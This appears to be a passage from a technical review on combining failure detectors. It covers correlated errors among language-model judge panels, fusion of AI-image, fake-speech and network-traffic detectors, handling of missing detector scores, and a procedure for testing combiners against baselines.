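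About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. The programmers hadn't copied from each other, as far as anyone knows, and programs from both universities shared faults. The students seem to have found the same parts of the problem hard. Knight and Leveson caution that the result comes from one small application and doesn't show that N-version programming is useless. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made code easier to produce.

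### Measuring diversity

In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) studied ten single-number measures of how well a set of detectors complement each other, and doubted that they help much in building real ensembles.

Detectors can differ in ways that don't help. Suppose two pairs of detectors are tested on the same 100 failures. In the first pair, both detectors catch 60 failures, exactly one catches another 20, and both miss the last 20. In the second pair, both catch 80 and exactly one catches the other 20. The disagreement measure, the share of cases on which exactly one of the two is right, is 0.2 for both pairs. The double-fault measure, the share that both get wrong, is 0.2 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

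Kuncheva and Whitaker give a more extreme example for a diversity measure based on how evenly the votes split. Two classifiers that are always right and one that is always wrong get the highest possible diversity score, and their majority vote is always right. Replacing one of the two good classifiers with another that is always wrong leaves the diversity score unchanged but makes the majority vote always wrong.

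Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten measures of diversity with ten ways of combining classifiers on two datasets. Only double fault (how often two classifiers are both wrong) and a measure of how unevenly errors cluster on hard cases correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of some combinations. This didn't surprise Shipp and Kuncheva, because both measures are indirectly tied to accuracy. For failure detection, this means an operator needs labelled failures to measure the kind of diversity that correlates with accuracy.

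### Language models that share mistakes

A language model that judges another model's answers is also a failure detector, and a panel of such judges combines the outputs of multiple detectors. Several studies since 2025 have measured how much the judges' errors overlap.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of the agreement above chance arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but these shared errors still mislead a panel of models. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike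 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the variance formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation with independent votes, the majority was right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

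Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent votes. Every model was wrong on 51 pairs, and about half of the wrong answers on those pairs were false reports of a contradiction. A few of these errors may be defensible, because the reference answers came from the majority of 100 people and some pairs are ambiguous. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one that did better on one dataset but worse than a plain majority on another.

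But a low correlation doesn't guarantee a good panel. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several panels choose the better of two responses. The table gives results for 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.933 |
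| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 0.900 |
| All eleven | 0.78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.915 |

The panel with the fewest effective judges had the best majority vote because its members were very accurate. Adding the five weak models to the six strong ones improved the result from 0.900 to 0.915, which fits the finding that weak models share few errors with strong ones.

The average correlation between judges' votes can fall even as a shared blind spot gets worse. To simulate a failure in one part of the panel, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on pairs where judges with a strong bias towards one position already favoured the worse response. As the share of reversed pairs rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Among decisions with at least 75% agreement, the share that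 were correct fell from 0.90 with 5% of pairs reversed to 0.79 with 20% reversed. An operator who looked only at the correlation would have concluded that the panel was becoming more independent. The experiment is artificial, but similar cases occurred in the unaltered data, where removing one group of correlated judges corrected 104 of 319 wrong majorities, though that count leaves out any correct majorities the removal may have overturned.

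Majority voting can also discard a correct answer that some models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A lone dissenter is often wrong, so trusting it over the majority doesn't solve the problem.

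Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions, so together they are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

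Choosing models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by measuring how much space a compression program saves when it stores two models' answers together, after allowing for the characters used. Pairs with less in common by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Differences in meaning had almost no relation to shared errors when only accuracy was controlled for (−0.02). The −0.22 correlation is weak, but the measure can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so it could serve as a first screen for choosing a panel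 of judges.

All of these results concern unintentional errors. Combining several weak detectors has generally not produced a strong one against an adversary who knows the detectors and can adapt to all of them at once.

### How a better AUROC can hide a rare failure

The AUROC for all failures is an average of the AUROCs for each type of failure, weighted by how common each type is. If a rare type makes up 5% of failures, a gain of 0.01 on the other 95% cancels a loss of 0.19 on the rare type.

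Averaging can easily cause such a loss. Suppose that common failures raise all five independent signals by one standard deviation, while a rare type, which makes up 5% of failures, raises only the fifth signal, by two standard deviations. The table compares the detection rates of three rules when each raises a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs.

| Rule | AUROC, all failures | Common failures detected | Rare failures detected |
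|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth signal alone | 0.77 | 26% | 64% |
| Average of five | 0.93 | 72% | 23% |
| Maximum of five | | 39% | 40% |

An operator who replaced the fifth detector with the average would see a large gain in AUROC but miss about three-quarters of the rare failures instead of about a third.

In the ImageNet comparison by Dadalto and colleagues, Fisher's rule had a better average AUROC than any single detector. That average hides the fact that at least one single detector beat Fisher's rule on the hardest collection and another beat it on textures.

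The same can happen to groups of people. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) averaged the predictions of ten networks trained on face photographs. When the networks predicted whether a person was at least 40, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, but the gap between men and women in the true positive rate widened by 1.7 points. But when the networks predicted gender, averaging narrowed the gap between age groups by 0.7 points, and on chest X-rays the gaps by age, sex and race changed by at most 0.8 points. A gap can also widen without either group doing worse, if one gains less than the other. The study is only indirect evidence about detectors, because its networks weren't detecting failures.

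Schweighofer and colleagues trace the effect to how much the networks disagree within each group. This would matter for detectors too because, by the variance formula, averaging reduces noise less when signals are more correlated. Suppose five signals have a correlation of 0.2 in one group of patients and 0.8 in another, and a failure raises each signal by one standard deviation in both groups. Averaging increases the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88 in the first group but only to 0.78 in the second.

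Separate figures for each failure type and group would reveal these differences, but only with enough cases. Among 200 labelled failures, a type that makes up 5% appears about ten times. In the example above, the fifth detector would catch about six of those ten and the average about two, and with so few cases that difference could partly be luck. An operator who knows that the rare type matters can give its detector a separate alarm. If the fifth detector is allowed a false alarm rate of 1% and the average 4%, the total stays at or below 5%. Detection of the rare failures then rises from 23% to at least 37%, while detection of the common ones falls from 72% to no lower than 69%.

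## Combiners facing new data and broken detectors

A trained combiner can fail when the data changes, because it still applies the weights it learned from the labelled record. It also needs a score from every detector. When a detector crashes or can't read a file, a substitute has to replace the missing score, and a bad substitute can determine the result.

Some of the most direct tests of these problems come from research on detecting fake images, fake speech and malicious network traffic. The combiners in these studies predict whether an input is fake or malicious, rather than whether a network's answer is wrong, but they merge detector scores in the same way.

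### A combiner for detecting fake images

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built and deployed a combiner to detect AI-generated images, and evaluated it in *Fusion Under Component Failure*. It merges five scores from three public detectors. A Swin network classifies the image by its content, Nonescape uses general-purpose image features, and AIDE detects traces of generation in fine detail. AIDE supplies three of the five scores because it has three versions, each trained on different fakes. The combiner consists of 100 small boosted trees, fitted on a separate collection of 67,231 images.

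The researchers tested it on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them photographs and half made by StyleGAN, an image generator from 2019. AUROC here is the probability that a generated face scores higher than a photograph.

| Method | Uses labels from the faces | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score (AIDE-ProGAN) | No | 0.9961 | 94.7% |
| Average of the five scores | No | 0.9913 | 87.1% |
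| Largest of the five scores | No | 0.9628 | 71.9% |
| Combiner fitted elsewhere | No | 0.9896 | 94.7% |
| Best single score, calibrated | Yes | 0.9960 | 96.6% |
| Combiner refitted on faces | Yes | 0.9985 | 98.1% |
| Logistic regression fitted on faces | Yes | 0.9989 | 98.2% |

The combiner fitted on other data ranked the images no better than a plain average and slightly worse than AIDE-ProGAN. That version of AIDE had trained on fakes from ProGAN, a generator of the same type as StyleGAN, so it happened to suit this dataset.

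The result changed when Singh and colleagues refitted the combiner. They scored each face with a combiner trained on other faces, and it beat the calibrated single score by 0.0025 in AUROC (95% interval 0.0014 to 0.0038). Logistic regression did about as well as the boosted trees.

An earlier draft of the paper concluded the opposite, that one calibrated detector beat the whole combiner. The comparison was unfair because the researchers had calibrated the detector with labels from the faces, which the combiner never used. They explain the error and withdraw the claim, but they still repeat it in their discussion of computing requirements.

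Equally accurate detectors can also make different kinds of errors, which matters in practice. AIDE-ProGAN and the combiner fitted elsewhere each got 106 of the 2,000 images wrong, but AIDE-ProGAN wrongly flagged 7 photographs and missed 99 fakes, while the combiner wrongly flagged 66 photographs and missed 40 fakes. If only 1% of incoming images were fake, about 57% of AIDE-ProGAN's alarms would be correct, compared with about 13% of the combiner's. A higher threshold would reduce the combiner's false alarms, so a fair comparison should set both detectors to the same false alarm rate.

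### Screenshots and compression

On a second dataset of 80 screenshots, 50 real and 30 AI-generated, none of the methods tested was clearly better than chance. The combiner, fitted on other data, had an AUROC of 0.41, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.55. The intervals for all five single scores also included 0.5. AIDE-ProGAN, the best score on faces, fell to an AUROC of 0.46.

The earlier draft also said that combining had made the drop worse, because the combiner's AUROC fell by 0.58 and AIDE-ProGAN's by 0.54. Singh and colleagues withdrew this claim too, after finding that the interval for the difference ran from −0.185 to 0.115. Intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so confirming a gap of 0.04 would take about 1,100 screenshots. The small sample would also make refitting on the screenshots risky. With 30 fakes and five scores, there are only six fakes per score, while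 logistic regression needed 20 to 50 events per variable in simulations by Van der Ploeg and colleagues.

The failure on screenshots may have little to do with their content. Singh and colleagues checked how the face images had been compressed. JPEG files contain a quantisation table, which sets how coarsely the format rounds off detail. In a sample of 250 photographs and 250 fakes, all the photographs had one table and all the fakes had another, and the photographs were more heavily compressed. A program could therefore separate the two groups by reading only the file header.

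Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Fake or JPEG?* that detectors learn from such differences. They trained a detector on a popular dataset in which the photographs are JPEG files and the fakes are uncompressed. When they tested it on uncompressed photographs of faces, it recognised 80.5% as real. This rose to 94.8% after light compression of the same photographs and to 100% after heavy compression. The photographs contained no traces of a generator for compression to destroy, so the detector was treating compression itself as evidence of a real photograph. Removing the differences in compression and image size from the training data raised accuracy on fakes from other generators by more than 11 percentage points.

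A detector like this would look better than it is on the faces and lose its advantage on the screenshots, which all went through similar rescaling and compression. The refitted combiner may also have learned to use the compression difference, so its gain might not carry over to other faces. Singh and colleagues suggest compressing both halves of the face dataset identically and scoring them again, but have not done so. The new compression would have to be at least as strong as the photographs' existing compression, because lighter compression would leave the old traces in place.

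### Learned and equal weights on speech and network traffic

Serrano, Duroselle and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion*, provide independent evidence on combiners that face new data. They built six fake-speech detectors, each on a different pretrained audio network, and compared two ways of combining their scores. One was a logistic regression fitted on a single collection of recordings. The other calibrated each detector on that collection and added the scores with equal weights.

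The table shows equal error rates, which are error rates at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings flagged as fake. Lower is better. XLS-R was the best single detector on average, and BEATs was the worst.

| Test recordings | BEATs | XLS-R | Logistic regression | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (InTheWild) | 42.0% | 5.6% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
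| Seven languages other than English (MLAAD) | 4.1% | 11.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| New types of fake (ASVspoof5) | 31.8% | 9.1% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Simulated disinformation (LlamaPartialSpoof) | 18.5% | 15.8% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Average | 24.1% | 10.6% | 10.2% | 8.6% |

The logistic regression and the equal-weight sum differ most on MLAAD, where the regression did much worse and BEATs was the best detector. On the recordings used to fit the regression, BEATs had an error rate of 15.9%, compared with at most 6.9% for the other detectors. The regression probably did worse on MLAAD because this high error rate led it to give BEATs little weight.

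Serrano and colleagues repeated the comparison with four detectors instead of six and with another way of building them. In all four versions, equal weights had the lower average error, but logistic regression was better on InTheWild. The error rates in the table are somewhat too low because the researchers used the test recordings to choose a layer from each network. But both combiners used the same layers, and the versions without this choice gave the same ranking.

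Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026), in *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, found a similar pattern when detecting traffic between infected computers and attackers. They trained on some recordings of network traffic and tested on others. Stacking had an F1 score of 0.781, compared with 0.856 for the best single model and 0.878 for a plain average of four models. These differences are only suggestive, because the scores varied widely across the five test groups and the significance test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with so few groups.

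Refitting lets a combiner drop a detector that has become useless, which an average can't do. In *WeDefense*, Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026) combined a speech detector trained on the ASVspoof5 collection with one trained on a different collection. On ASVspoof5 test recordings, the first had an error rate of 8.08% and the second 34.5%. Averaging their scores gave 10.25%, while a logistic regression fitted on ASVspoof5 development data gave 8.10%. The regression effectively discarded the second detector, so it did no better than the first alone.

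Refitting can't supply information that the detectors lack. When Zhang and colleagues combined two detectors trained on the other collection, refitting on ASVspoof5 data reduced the error only to 21.7%.

An operator with too few labels to refit all the combiner's weights can still recalibrate the combined score by fitting only a slope and an offset. Zhang and colleagues did this for a single ASVspoof5 detector, and a weighted measure of its decision errors fell from 0.417 to 0.224. Recalibration corrects the threshold but leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, so it cannot help if the combiner gives too much weight to the wrong detector.

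### When a detector returns nothing

All five scores were available for each of the 2,080 faces and screenshots, so those tests could not show how the combiner handles a broken detector. Singh and colleagues therefore tried 14 files, most of them unusual or damaged. The system scored ordinary variations, such as greyscale images, normally. When no detector could read a file, the system correctly reported an error instead of a result.

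Two images with unusual dimensions caused serious mistakes. For an image of a single pixel, only Nonescape returned a score, a 0.019 probability that the image was fake, but the combiner returned 0.9985. For a strip of 4,096 by 3 pixels, Nonescape and the Swin network returned 0.28 and 0.22, and the combiner returned 0.9991. The system warned that some detectors had failed, but its answer contradicted every working detector.

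The cause was the way boosted trees handle missing values. A missing score can't be compared with a tree's cut-offs, so the tree sends it in a default direction at each branch. According to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describe the type of library used here, the software learns these directions during training. But the combiner had never trained on scores marked as missing, so either direction would fit the training data equally well, and the stored direction isn't based on what a missing score means.

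Singh and colleagues checked this by replacing all five scores with the same kind of substitute. Half of the faces were fake, so a combiner with no evidence should return about 0.5.

| Substitute for all five scores | Estimated probability of a fake |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0006 |
| Missing-value marker | 0.9995 |
| Average value of each score | 0.599 |

The working detector had little effect on the log-odds of a fake. With every score missing, they were about 7.6. Nonescape's score of 0.019 lowered them only to about 6.5, still far above zero, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

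Other libraries have different defaults. If a signal had no missing values in training, scikit-learn sends a missing value to the branch that received the most training examples. *Missing Values*, a page in H2O's documentation, describes the same rule. CatBoost's *Missing values processing* says that the library treats a missing value as lower than all others by default. In a combiner of feature distances, that would make an input with a missing distance look normal.

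Recording a failed detector's score as 0 is also wrong, because a score of 0 from these detectors means that the image is certainly real. An early version of the system did this, so a failure to read an image counted as strong evidence that the image was real. The same code had produced the combiner's training data, so that data also contained false zeros.

Replacing missing scores with averages does less harm than using zeros or missing-value markers, but training the combiner with missing scores helps more. Singh and colleagues fitted a combiner on complete scores for the faces, then deleted half of the scores at random. Its AUROC fell from 0.9985 to 0.938 with averages, 0.878 with missing-value markers and 0.873 with zeros. When they refitted the combiner on data with the same kind of gaps, its AUROC was about 0.972 with each substitute.

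A combiner trained with some missing scores can still fail if missing scores become more common. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) prove that the best linear model for the old data can then do arbitrarily worse than always predicting the average. For example, a combiner might give two nearly identical detectors weights of 51 and −50. If both return 0.8, the weighted sum is 0.8. If the second fails and the software records a zero, the sum jumps to 40.8. The proof assumes that the data doesn't show which values are missing. If the data does show this, the problem becomes an ordinary covariate shift, so an operator should store a separate flag for each detector that fails.

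### When scores go missing together

AIDE's three scores were missing for both oddly shaped images because all three versions use the same step to select image patches, and that step fails on such shapes. Deleting scores at random rarely removes all three at once. If each score is missing independently 10% of the time, all three are missing in only 0.1% of cases.

The same kind of outage had already occurred in practice on Apple computers, where an error in the graphics software made AIDE return invalid numbers for every image. The combiner treated them as missing and presented a result from two detectors as if all three had contributed. The same document received a probability of 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another. The system now tests AIDE on a fixed input at startup and moves the detector to the main processor if the output is invalid.

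Singh and colleagues propose a rule outside the combiner to prevent both mistakes on the odd images. The system gives an answer only if detectors with at least two different architectures return scores. The rule counts architectures instead of scores because AIDE alone could supply three of the five scores, and one fault can affect all three. If the rule is met but some scores are missing, the system averages the rest. It gives no answer for the single pixel and returns 0.25 for the strip, in line with the two working detectors.

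Singh and colleagues devised the rule after seeing the two mistakes and tested it only on them. A strip three pixels high contains so little to classify that giving no answer might be better than giving 0.25. The average can also be inaccurate, as the faces showed, and one of two working architectures may perform poorly, as the Swin network did on the faces, with an AUROC of only 0.62. Three architectures form only four combinations of two or more, so an operator could fit and test a separate combiner for each.

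Rules for missing scores cannot catch a score that looks valid but is wrong. The Swin network lists its "artificial" label first, while the other detectors list theirs second. Code that reads the second value from every detector would turn Swin's 90% probability of a fake into 10%. Singh and colleagues found this error in their own system and now look up the label by name. Scoring a few images with known answers each time the system starts would also reveal the error.

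### How to test a combiner before relying on it

These failures suggest a test in six steps:

1. Choose the best single detector using training data, and calibrate it with the same labels that the combiner uses. Include an equal-weight sum as a second baseline.
2. Keep related inputs, such as all the images from one patient, in the same part of the data. Fit every processing step on the training part only.
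3. Repeat the test on a dataset from another source, after checking that compression or file format doesn't reveal the answers.
4. Leave one type of failure out of training and test on it. Repeat this for each type.
5. Switch off detectors that share code or hardware together, and check the result when all scores are missing.
6. Calculate an interval for the difference between the combiner and each baseline on the same inputs.

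A combiner's apparent gain can depend almost entirely on the choice of baseline. Deng and Wang (2026), in *Fusion Gains Depend on the Implementation and the Calibration Target*, tested models that use two data sources to predict a range for a numerical value. Across 18 tasks, a linear combiner improved the score by 6.0% compared with a model that used one source. When the single-source model also got a second stage of training, the combiner's advantage fell to 0.1%, so nearly all of the gain had come from the extra training rather than the second source.

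Processing mistakes can be just as misleading. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues replaced each connection's software fingerprint with a count of how common it was. When they deliberately counted across the whole dataset, including the test set, F1 for one group of signals rose by 0.28. By comparison, the plain average outperformed the best single model by only 0.022.

The fourth step adapts a method from Shafaei, Schmidt and Little's *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018). They fitted detectors to separate familiar images from one collection of unfamiliar images, then tested the detectors on a different unfamiliar collection. Testing on the same unfamiliar collection used for fitting gave overly optimistic results. In a hospital, a combiner whose training failures are all blurred images may learn only to recognise blur. Testing it on faint lesions or images from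 a new scanner would show whether it can detect other kinds of failure.

For the last step, an operator can draw a random sample of the test inputs with replacement and compute both AUROCs on it. Repeating this 2,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the differences gives a paired interval. Some images are hard for both systems, so comparing the systems on the same images removes part of the variation those images cause.

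If the inputs come in groups, the operator should draw whole groups. The 17,577 network connections in the study by Nguyen-Huu and colleagues formed only 2,132 groups with shared labels and signals. An interval computed as if all the connections were independent could be about three times too narrow.

The test can lead to a decision not to combine. Deng and Wang tried a rule that used the combiner only if it beat the best single-source model on separate development data. Compared with always using the single-source model, the rule improved the average score by 2.2% to 6.3%, depending on the type of combiner and the calibration method. But with one calibration method, the rule did worse than the single-source model in 4% to 6% of runs. With the other, it did worse in 19% to 23% of runs for three of the four types of combiner.
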